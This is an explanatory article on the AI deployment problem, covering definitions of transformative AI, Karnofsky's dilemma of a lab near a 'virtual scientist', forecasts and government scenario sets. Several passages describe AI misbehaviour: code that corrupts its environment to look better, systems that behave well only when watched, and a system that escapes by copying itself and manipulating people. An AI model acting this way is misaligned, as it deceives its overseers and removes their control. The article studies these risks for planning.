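# The AI deployment problem: how transformative AI could arrive and how companies, governments and researchers could respond

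## What transformative AI is and what the deployment problem asks

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by automating most scientific and technical work. The AI deployment problem is the question of how and when to build and use such systems while nobody is sure how safe they are or how close other developers are to having their own. Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) framed the problem this way in 2022. It concerns the companies that build the most capable AI systems, the governments that could regulate those companies or start their own projects, and the researchers who try to find out whether a given system is safe.

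### How large a change the term implies

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, AI qualifies if it meets any of three conditions. First, it could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. Second, it could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Third, it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. Transformative AI does not have to be conscious or good at every kind of task. A system that read the scientific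 literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could count even if it were useless at most other human work. This makes it different from "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser wrote that most people who encountered the definition's comparison with the Industrial Revolution imagined too small a change, partly because the common phrase "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a much lesser one. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They shifted far more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

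*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) compares four earlier definitions of transformative AI, finds all of them somewhat ambiguous and proposes a scale with three levels. Each level involves change that no motivated group could in practice reverse. AI is "narrowly transformative" if it does to one domain what nuclear weapons did to warfare, "transformative" if it alters most of life as electricity did, and "radically transformative" only if it matches the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's transformative AI is therefore the top level of this scale, and a policy paper that uses the term for change comparable to electricity is discussing a much smaller event.

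Economists define the term in still other ways. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) to at least three to five times its historical rate. For a conference in September 2025, the same three economists asked participants to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes this as millions of systems at or above the level of the best human minds in nearly every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which calls the exact meaning "somewhat fuzzy", reserves the term for machines that do every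 economically valuable task better than people, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the same standard.

The choice of definition matters because it changes when the deployment problem begins. A jump in productivity shows up in the statistics only after firms have started using a system, which is too late for a developer who has to decide beforehand. A standard that requires machines to outperform people at every paid task could also be met too late, because a system that automates research could be dangerous, or could help build dangerous successors, before machines can do the work of plumbers and nurses. Karnofsky's looser standard suits the problem better, though it leaves a good deal to judgement.

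### Training, weights and misalignment

Developers make modern AI systems mostly by training them, not by writing out rules. They start with a very large set of numbers, called model weights. They then run the system on examples or tasks and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the results score better. For practical purposes, the weights are the system, because anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run it, whether they bought, downloaded or stole the copy.

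The score often reflects what a human supervisor or an automatic check rates as good work, and that rating can be mistaken. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that writes code which seems to do its job but also corrupts the development environment, so that the code appears to perform better than it did. If the supervisor misses this and raises the score, training reinforces the behavior. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but the deployment problem concerns systems capable enough that pursuing such aims could take control away from humans.

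Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors, makes speed part of the deployment problem. A developer whose systems do useful research could pull ahead of its rivals sooner than anyone has planned for, or a rival could catch up just as quickly. The strength of this effect is unsettled. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Davidson on the conditions under which automated AI research produces explosive growth, and describes those conditions as demanding.

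### The lab with a virtual scientist three months away

To illustrate the problem, Karnofsky imagined an AI lab whose leaders are at least 95% confident that they could scale up one of their systems into a "virtual scientist" in three months, at a price they can afford. They could use it to automate science and engineering and would quickly develop extremely advanced technologies. But they are not confident that they could align it, and they think they would need at least another year to do so. They also have little idea whether other labs are close to building something similar.

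They could build it and hope it goes well. They could propose that all the labs proceed carefully, but they would have to decide what to show the other labs, and a competitor shown proof that a virtual scientist is three months away might respond by hurrying. They could go to their government, but it is just as unclear what to ask for and whom to ask. When Karnofsky wrote about this problem, he knew of no plausible proposal for what a lab in this position should do, and of at most a handful of people trying to produce one.

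The lab has to decide about more than a product launch. Training alone may be dangerous, because a capable enough system with internet access could exploit security holes, copy itself elsewhere and find people to manipulate before the company sells anything.

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, said such a company has to balance two risks: action risk, that its own system causes a catastrophe, and inaction risk, that someone less careful causes one while the company waits. Elsewhere he compared the situation to a race through a minefield, where any runner who moves too fast may set off a mine large enough to endanger all the others.

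Inaction risk is the harder of the two to judge because it depends on guessing what others will do. Two companies that would both prefer to go slowly could end up hurrying because each suspects the other will. Karnofsky could imagine a case for deploying a risky system to forestall a riskier one, but only as a last resort. He wanted a high bar for that decision because any developer is prone to believe that the world is better off if it goes first.

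*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites a result by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman that the best pace of adoption for society may be gradual when a transformative technology's harms are uncertain and its adopters do not bear all of them. A planner acting for society as a whole could choose that pace, but a company cannot choose it for its rivals. Much of the deployment problem is that what looks wise to each developer alone differs from what would be wise for all of them together.

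### The premises and who disputes them

The dilemma rests on three premises: powerful AI may come soon, misalignment is a real risk, and safety is hard to measure.

The problem of measuring safety gets the least attention, but it accounts for much of the difficulty. Developers can train out bad behaviour that they see, but this may teach a system to behave well only where people are watching and could stop it. The decisive test would be to give the system real power and see what it does, and nobody can run that test safely. Karnofsky called this the King Lear problem, after the king who learned how his daughters would treat him only once he had given them his kingdom. He admitted in 2022 that he could not easily describe even a hypothetical experiment whose result would make him confident that a system was safe. If researchers found such an experiment, the lab in his example would still face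 rivals, but it would know what it was risking and could show them the evidence.

People disagree most openly about timing. Muehlhauser repeated Open Philanthropy's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but called his organisation's view "very contentious". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) counters such forecasts with research on slowing productivity, including an estimate that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes AI's economic effects so far as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. Even Agrawal and colleagues, who take the prospect very seriously, give weight to the economist Ben Jones's argument that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human habits would hold innovation back however much machine intelligence was available.

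These are good reasons to doubt that growth will explode on schedule, but weaker reasons to dismiss the deployment problem. A lab could have a dangerous system on its computers long before the first drug designed by that system got through trials. We can use the falling productivity of human researchers to estimate how much automated research would have to deliver, but not to judge whether anyone can build it.

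In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky thought it plausible that aligning roughly human-level AI would be easy, or that there would be no problem to solve, and also plausible that it would be fiendishly hard. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, he thought the situation would be nerve-wracking, because so many projects might try to build powerful systems and leave out the extra 10%.

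### From one company's decision to the wider question

Much of the writing on the problem focuses on a single firm. Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma that could develop transformative AI within a year and had six months to two years before anyone else was likely to deploy something comparable. He set it in a world otherwise much like that of 2022 and listed what Magma and its partner, an imagined international agency, should do. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, also uses Magma but has it address only the most extreme dangers, such as AI systems, or the people who control them, gaining overwhelming military force.

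The scenario makes the choices concrete, but it assumes answers to most of what a real planner would want to know. It assumes that Magma has a lead and knows roughly how long it is, and that both Magma and the agency mean well. Without the lead, Magma would also lose the months it has for safety work. If a government ran the most advanced project, officials with military rivals would make the decision instead of executives with investors. If model weights circulated freely, there might be no single decision to make, because many people who have never met would each be making small ones.

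In its broad sense, the deployment problem covers several pathways, or broad courses by which transformative AI could arrive. Each pathway is defined by who leads, by how much, how fast things move and under what rules. The problem also involves people who will never launch an AI system. Governments can require measures that companies can only propose to one another. Independent researchers may have no say over any particular system, but they could supply the evidence about safety that executives and ministers lack.

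### What would count as a good response

Karnofsky's goal was deliberately modest. He wanted advanced technology to be safe and broadly available, and the world's governance to stay mostly as it is, with the same governments over the same populations. He thought improving on those arrangements was a task for the world as a whole, not for an AI company or its systems. He presented this as an outcome that many parties could accept, not as the ideal one.

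He also proposed that plans should be "cooperation-compatible", meaning that a developer or government could announce its plan publicly and others who expected it to follow the plan would be reasonably likely to cooperate. His example of a plan that fails this test is one by an actor that intends to use transformative AI to impose a world government by force and trusts only its own judgement in doing so. The actor would have to keep this plan secret, and any rival who guessed it would have a strong reason to race.

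Solving alignment would not by itself achieve the goal. Even assuming extraordinary luck, with alignment easy and the people at every leading developer working for the good of the world, Karnofsky found it daunting to describe the steps to a good outcome. It is unclear whether ordinary commercial sale of aligned AI would be enough or would need regulation, and of what kind. If digital beings with interests of their own became possible, society would also have to decide who could create them and whether they could vote. Two parts of the goal, wide access and safety, are also in tension. The more people have access to a very powerful system, the more of them can use it to do harm, so a plan may have to give up some access for safety.

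Many people would want a different standard. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* urges readers to prepare for more than an AI takeover. One reader replied in a comment that nobody has shown that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) can be aligned, even in principle, and called for an enforced global moratorium until someone can build it safely or the world agrees to take the remaining risk. In the meantime, that reader would not aim to make such technology broadly available.

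Economists raise an objection about income. If machines take over all paid work, people without capital lose their earnings, even if they can use the machines freely. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* examines what would let that majority share in the growth. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal likewise list income distribution and decision-making power alongside safety risks among nine "Grand Challenges".

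Leaving governance alone will appeal least to people who live under bad governments, whose rulers could stay in power with much better tools. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that widespread surveillance could irreversibly change how well authoritarian states suppress dissent. Some who work on the long-run future would object for a more philosophical reason. They hold that almost all that matters is the chance of a nearly perfect future, or of avoiding a nearly worst one, so an outcome that most parties can tolerate may seem inadequate to them. Karnofsky doubted that the great majority of people would endorse such all-or-nothing views on reflection. Compromise is also practical, because developers and governments who will never agree on ethics still have to find one another's plans tolerable enough not to race.

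## Why the question is called urgent, and the case for leaving parts of it until later

In 2022 Karnofsky listed the deployment problem among eleven questions that were holding up useful work on AI, and he wanted anyone able to make progress on them to consider trying. The case for urgency has five premises: the stakes are high, the decision may come soon and have to be made quickly, preparation takes years, few people work on the problem, and funders, companies and governments could use the answers to decide what to do now. A planner who rejects any one of these premises has some reason to work on something else first.

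### The five premises

The belief that AI could change the world this much is now fairly common among AI forecasters. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. That is a 35% chance of a change at least as large as agriculture, roughly Karnofsky's standard for transformative AI. A large impact need not be bad, and 57.5% of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. But the deployment problem arises as soon as there is a sizeable chance of a very powerful system and real doubt about its safety.

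The time available to decide depends on how quickly transformative AI develops as well as when it arrives. Karnofsky sketched three possible courses. In the fastest, a self-improving system goes from not very capable to able to take over the world within weeks, with no clear warning. In a slower one, it takes roughly five to ten years to get from a world much like today's to one whose economy at least doubles every year. In the slowest, broadly accepted signs appear well over a decade before any point of no return, so people could debate the deployment problem publicly in time to affect the outcome. Anyone who thinks the question isn't urgent needs to be fairly confident that development will be slow, because even if transformative AI arrives late, the final stage could take only weeks.

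In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord gives examples of how long preparation takes. A book needs about five years to go from first plan to real influence. AI governance meant nothing to Ord ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field, described it to him. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Several measures that Karnofsky had in mind also look slow, such as setting up working channels between labs and governments and making information security much stronger. A lab that started on them three months before it had a virtual scientist could not expect to finish in time. Ord also thinks nobody can wait for the forecasts to settle, because he expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only crude responses will be left.

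The premise that few people work on the problem is the most dated. Karnofsky estimated that all organisations together employed fewer than 20 people full-time on his whole list of questions. The hundreds of practitioners Ord mentions make that estimate look out of date, though they cover a much wider field and many presumably work on nearer matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, but that mostly reflects more research on making systems safe rather than more thought about when to deploy them. A lab close to transformative AI also now has general proposals to draw on, including the two Magma plans, which assume a lead, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is mentioned in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

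The remaining premise is that answers would change what people do. If alignment is very hard, funders should spend heavily on persuading developers and governments to hold back together. If it is easy, they could help the most careful developers go faster. These policies work against each other, so a funder who doesn't know how hard alignment is has reason to do little of either. Karnofsky thought good answers could determine how billions of dollars are spent.

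This looks like the weakest of the five premises, because it assumes that research can settle such questions well enough to act on. Open Philanthropy built a rough spreadsheet of which country might gain a decisive lead and what that would mean for the long run. Karnofsky wrote that people would rightly mock anyone who relied on it, in its existing form, for a high-stakes decision. Less ambitious exercises were more useful. When he worked through a range of imagined scenarios, he noticed that protecting a trained AI from theft was extremely hard and extremely important in many of them. A company could act on that finding without knowing which scenario it was in.

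### When forecasters expect it

Forecasts range from 2028 to mid-century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when there will be an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to Chen's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI, which it defined strictly. The system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

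| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, on OpenAI's own target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Forethought, Kokotajlo's forecast | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Forethought, Ord's forecast | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
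| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, in the panel's majority view | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, in the panel's majority view | Median 2050, if before 2100; 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |

The Automated Coder concerns one occupation within one company, so it could arrive years before AGI, and both forecasts could be right. Kokotajlo's 2030 and the panel's 2050 do conflict, because both dates are for AI that can do nearly all mental work. The Institute's conditions on price and availability explain little of the 20-year gap.

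The panel's date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI is roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Yet the experts give a 35% chance that AI will have an impact as large as agriculture's by 2040. The comparison is rough, because one set of figures consists of medians and the other of averages. But it suggests that some experts expect AI to transform the world before it passes the Institute's test for AGI, and the deployment problem depends on when that transformation happens.

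Neither camp's record settles the matter. The experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already estimated a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. Kokotajlo has moved his dates in both directions. A few years ago, his median for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs was 2027. He later pushed his dates back, then in early 2026 moved his date for the Automated Coder up from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's later update moved its dates slightly earlier again.

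OpenAI's date is a target, and the company has an interest in seeming close to it. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built its automated research intern, a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, presented this as a step towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI's own figures are more modest. By October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

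Ord advises planning for the whole range of possible arrival dates. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at the level of top experts implies a 28% chance that it arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

### What an early or a late date would call for

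Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies very likely achieves this first, better software rapidly makes AI more capable, and governments have no binding agreement on transformative AI. Urgent work would then rely on detailed plans that use current safety techniques, and on researchers and officials who can carry them out straight away. Recruiting students would mostly help too late.

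By 2035 other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders, and by 2045 China is about as likely as the United States to be in front. If transformative AI arrives that late, investments that take many years to produce results look much better. For example, funders could support politicians in junior offices who may rise to influential ones, or help build an AI safety field in China. Such work is just as urgent if AI arrives late, because much of its value comes from starting early.

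Which date to prepare for depends partly on where effort does the most good. In a research note it describes as rough, Forethought estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because extreme concentration of power is more likely with the earlier date. At the upper figure, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have to cut it by 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought found it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers could do this, but not that funders could, because large sums take time to spend well.

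Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A project that takes five years to produce results therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value, and he suspects that people in the field underrate such projects. In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, one reader countered that work aimed at early dates transfers fairly well to later ones, and better than work aimed at later dates transfers to early ones. That seems right for security and for methods of testing AI systems, but it is less convincing for plans built around particular companies and officials, who may be gone by 2035.

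### The case for waiting

*Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay from February 2026, starts from the view that AI will probably transform the world, but advises strategy researchers to leave many of the most important questions for later because they don't have time for them all. At some point AI will do much of this research itself, and humanity's capacity for it could grow a hundredfold. If nobody needs a question answered before then, today's work on it would be a tiny part of the total, and could be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems. The essay's rough guess is that this point is five years away, with a range of one and a half to fifteen years. It recommends that researchers spend the time until then on decisions that must be made before that point, and on getting good help from AI sooner.

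Anyone who wants to work now on a question that could be left until later therefore has to justify doing so. Most work on governing superintelligence could wait, and so could detailed laws for living alongside superintelligent agents, the division of space and the exact terms of deals with AI systems. Researchers should instead ask whether systems weaker than superintelligence might already seek power, which of society's checks and balances would fail once AI plays a large role, and which early choices will be hard to reverse. Even a postponed question deserves a quick first answer, in case it can't wait after all.

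Readers pointed out that some work, such as defending against biological threats, involves delays that more analysis cannot remove. One reader added that people learn how to automate work by doing some of it by hand, much as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do.

### How far doubt weakens the case

The fullest reply in the comments came from Ord, who put numbers on it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that more than 100 times as much work gets done on a late question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that no appreciable extra work gets done. A common assumption is that the value of an extra hour of research falls in proportion to the total hours spent. An hour today then keeps its full value if the later work never happens and at most about 1% if it does:

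0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

The hour loses about half its value, whereas the argument for postponing seemed to imply a loss of 99%. If the chance that the later work gets done rises to 90%, the hour keeps 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its value, roughly a tenfold discount. A researcher whose best late question looks three times as valuable as the best early one before the discount should work on the late question at 50% and the early one at 90%. Making the later work a million times larger changes almost nothing, because the result depends mainly on the chance that it never gets done.

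The same assumption can be used to divide a whole field's effort. Ord concluded that a late question should get half as much work as an equally important early one if there is a 50% chance that AI will take it over, and a tenth as much if the chance is 90%. With 33 researchers and one question of each kind, 22 would work on the early question and 11 on the late one in the first case, and 30 and 3 in the second. In both cases, the late question gets more work than the quick first answer described in the essay would need.

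Ord admitted that his result might depend partly on his choice between no help and overwhelming help. Adding a middle case changes the result only a little. With equal chances of no extra work, ten times as much and a hundred times as much, an hour of work today keeps (1 + 0.1 + 0.01) / 3, or 37%, of its value.

One defender of the essay accepted the arithmetic but disputed how Ord used it. The defender argued that someone working on a question that could wait, in case AI help doesn't arrive, should consider how much anyone could achieve in a world without that help. That world may be worse, which could make work there matter more or less. The defender also thought a probability above 90% was often reasonable. For example, people before the Industrial Revolution could sensibly have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the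 Moon.

Ord still thought such confidence was justified for only a few questions. Outsiders might not have access to the best systems, people might need the analysis early to win others over to it, and AI might become good at engineering well before conceptual work. OpenAI's figures give this last worry some support, since success varied widely even within technical work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run its models. The Moon comparison is persuasive for questions that will not arise until long after AI can do strategy, but much less so for questions that come up during a rapid jump in AI ability, when AI's help would arrive at almost the same time as the need for it.

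### What cannot wait

Most of the deployment problem cannot be left until later. A lab has to decide whether to build a virtual scientist before it can ask one for advice. Once the system exists, its advice on whether to trust it is only as good as its alignment, which is still in doubt. So even someone who accepts the argument for postponing has to work out beforehand when a developer should train such a system or use it internally, what evidence of safety would be enough, and what to tell rivals and governments.

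Another reason some preparation cannot wait is that AI could speed up the planning without removing the delays in carrying it out. Companies need time to secure their model weights, and they cannot undo a theft. Legislatures need time to pass laws, and states that want an agreement on AI need time to build ways of checking that others comply. Ord and the essay's defender also agreed that it could be important to affect whether AI analysis arrives in time. That gives researchers a reason to test now whether AI systems give sound strategic advice, and governments a reason to secure access to them.

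Other parts can wait with less risk. Nobody needs to decide yet who may create digital beings, whether those beings should vote, or how to govern a world that already has superintelligence. By Ord's arithmetic, a few people should work on these questions anyway, while developers and governments avoid early choices that would settle them by accident.

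## Choosing the pathways to plan for and telling which one is under way

How a developer or government should respond to powerful AI depends heavily on who builds it first and how closely others follow. A company a year ahead of its rivals can spend months testing a system before using it, whereas a company two weeks ahead probably can't. Nobody knows which of these situations will occur, so planners work with a small set of possible futures, and how they choose that set largely determines what they prepare for.

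### Starting from decisions

Karnofsky described one way to build a set of pathways in his *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*. The planner lists many plausible situations in which a lab or government is close to transformative AI, works out the best move in each, and then looks for what the answers have in common. When Karnofsky tried this, he produced a simple flowchart for a fairly broad class of situations and concluded that securing a trained system against theft matters in many of them.

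The method is useful because very different situations can call for the same action. If a lab is a year ahead, theft of its model weights would erase that lead. If the race is tied, theft would add another competitor, and if there is an agreement to hold back, it would give the system to someone outside the agreement. The lab has reason to protect its weights in all three situations.

But the planner cannot tell from this method whether the list is complete. Someone who thinks mostly about companies may write 30 situations about companies and none about armies. Karnofsky admitted that playing with "wacky hypothetical scenarios" did not have an impressive record. He also thought the writer should ideally know enough about AI development to judge what building such a system and assessing its safety would involve.

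In nearcasting, a term Karnofsky introduced in 2022, planners reduce guesswork by assuming that the key events, above all the development of transformative AI, happen in a world much like today's. They assume that the leading companies, training methods and governments are roughly the present ones, and ask what those companies and governments should do. Karnofsky's plan for Magma was a nearcast.

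A nearcaster can use facts about real companies and laws, and can repeat the exercise as those facts change. The method also focuses on the case that leaves the least time to revise plans. People will have had many chances to revise a nearcast made in 2026 if transformative AI arrives in 2045, but they may have to act on the original if it arrives in 2028.

Nearcasts go out of date quickly because they assume a world like today's. Karnofsky gave Magma a lead of six months to two years, but by November 2026 the best public models of the two leading companies were level on a widely used index. A nearcast made then would have to start with the two companies level. Nearcasting is also a poor guide to what happens if transformative AI arrives late, when other companies or another country may be ahead.

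### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) uses a third method, which starts from uncertainties. The office wrote the scenarios quickly in 2023, to have them ready for that November's AI Safety Summit, and consulted more than 70 experts. It described the method more fully in a revised edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

It began by choosing five factors that were both very important and very uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each factor, the office described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. In the current version of the access axis, for example, a few companies and countries monopolise the most advanced AI at one end, while at the other many compete and everyone can afford the best systems. Five axes with two ends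 each give

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations.

The office then checked each outcome against every other and removed combinations that were implausible or contradictory, which left 13. Experts voted to keep the five they judged most diverse and informative, and the office wrote a full story for each.

A single judgement can greatly change the result of this procedure. If the experts decide that very capable AI cannot go together with very little use of it, they rule out every combination containing that pair. The other three axes can take 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 positions, so this one decision removes 8 of the 32 combinations, or a quarter. The office kept something close to this pair in the scenario it called Unpredictable Advanced AI. The vote leaves even more room for choice, since there are 1,287 ways to pick five scenarios from 13. A different panel could have followed the same steps and produced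 quite a different set.

The final scenarios received scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each axis.

| Axis | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

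In the last row, no scenario scores above 3 for cooperation, and the only one that reaches 3 is the one in which AI disappoints. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out largely favourable futures and any new UK government policy so that it could test policies under difficult conditions. That is reasonable for its purpose, but a planner who relied only on these five scenarios would never have to consider what to do if states agreed to limit very capable AI.

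### The 2026 revision and the speed of takeoff

When the office revised the scenarios in June 2026, it kept the five uncertainties, slightly altered, and added a sixth by separating AI's effect on jobs from how widely AI is used. The six are now capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. The scores are relative to the present, so even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

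The Government Office for Science sorted its five new scenarios into three trajectories, according to whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks. In Slow Burn, the limits of current designs and shortages of computing power and specialised data hold development back after 2028. AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, and its economic effect is small. In Open Frontier, AI is about as capable, but freely downloadable systems have nearly caught up with the rest, many companies and countries compete, and attackers generally benefit more from this than defenders.

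If progress continues, AI matches most people at most mental tasks. Augmented Growth is an economic boom in which people still supervise most work and allied countries share safety standards but struggle to verify compliance. The office added this scenario, which had no counterpart in the 2023 set, to balance the risks with more opportunity. In Transformation Economy, firms displace people from most tasks, and most of the profits go outside the UK.

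Take-Off is the only scenario on the steepest trajectory. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all mental tasks. The United States controls access to them, China is close behind, and both sides neglect safety. The systems have picked up hidden goals in training and gained significant control over critical infrastructure.

These trajectories describe how far AI has come by a particular year, while Karnofsky's three speeds of takeoff describe how long the last stretch takes. He attached a different distribution of power to each speed. If the last stretch takes only weeks, a fairly small organisation with a small head start might be all that matters. If it takes five to ten years, a few companies or a single country could have a decisive, self-reinforcing lead. If clear warning comes well over a decade ahead, the major countries stay fairly close together throughout.

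Karnofsky openly stipulated these links between speed and power without arguing that one follows from the other, and he said that the features could be mixed. Fast progress doesn't have to produce a runaway leader. In the government's Take-Off scenario, AI improves extremely quickly and China still keeps up. A planner therefore has to treat speed and the size of the lead as separate questions.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios with two endings each. Its main variables are whether AI-run research makes progress fast or leaves it gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced AI.

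### Five pathways

Most of the futures in these sets fit one of five pathways. The boundaries between the pathways are a matter of judgement, particularly how many months of lead are enough to use.

| Pathway | Who leads | Lead | Speed | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide spread | Nobody for long, and many people run capable systems themselves | A few months at most, soon lost | Usually gradual | Hard to enforce on so many developers and users |
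| Single leader | One developer | Several months to two years | Gradual or fast | National law, and largely the leader's own policies |
| Close race | Two or more companies | Days to a few months | Fast, with AI doing a growing share of AI research | Too weak to remove the pressure to keep up |
| Rival state programmes | Governments that run or direct development | Uncertain, because states keep secrets | Gradual or fast | Each state's own, with security first |
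| Agreed limits | States acting together | Matters less than compliance | Deliberately restrained | Shared across borders, with verification |

A takeoff that lasts only weeks could happen on the single-leader, close-race or rival-state pathway. It is hard to reconcile with agreed limits unless someone breaks the agreement.

The published scenarios fit these pathways with varying success.

| Pathway | Government Office for Science, 2023 | Government Office for Science, 2026 | CFG |
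|---|---|---|---|
| Wide spread | AI "Wild West"; Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open Frontier | Plateau, with the ending "Decentralised mayhem" |
| Single leader | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, if one system pulls ahead | None | None that fits closely |
| Close race | None that fits closely | Transformation Economy, loosely | Big AI, loosely; Take-off |
| Rival state programmes | None | Take-Off | Later stages of Take-off, in part |
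| Agreed limits | None | Augmented Growth, in part | A storyline in which the US, China and the EU oversee one another |
| No transformative AI by about 2030 | AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Plateau, with the ending "A bright winter" |

AI Disrupts the Workforce is not in the table because it concerns capable but narrow systems controlled by technology firms, not competition between those firms. The scenarios in the bottom row describe a delay, after which any of the five pathways could still follow, so they are not a separate pathway. *AI 2027*, a story by Kokotajlo and others about companies automating AI research, belongs with the close race. The four scenarios of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants an international halt, include one with agreed limits.

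The government's Take-Off scenario could also go under the close race, but it fits better with rival state programmes because an arms race between two countries drives it. Augmented Growth only partly matches agreed limits, since its shared standards make AI safer without necessarily slowing it. CFG's storyline comes closer, with three blocs watching one another's AI supply chains and hoping to keep the peace for two more years, by which time new tamper-proof chips could record and restrict all training.

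Pathways can also mix or follow one another. In CFG's Decentralised mayhem, a company called FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in 2027, and rivals hire away its researchers. Four months later another company publishes the weights of a comparable system, with safeguards meant to stop people retraining it for harm. By December outsiders have broken the safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China pass matching laws against publishing the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In about a year, one company has briefly led, the technology has spread widely, and governments have reached a limited agreement, so a company that had planned only for the first few months would have been no help with the later stages.

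### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

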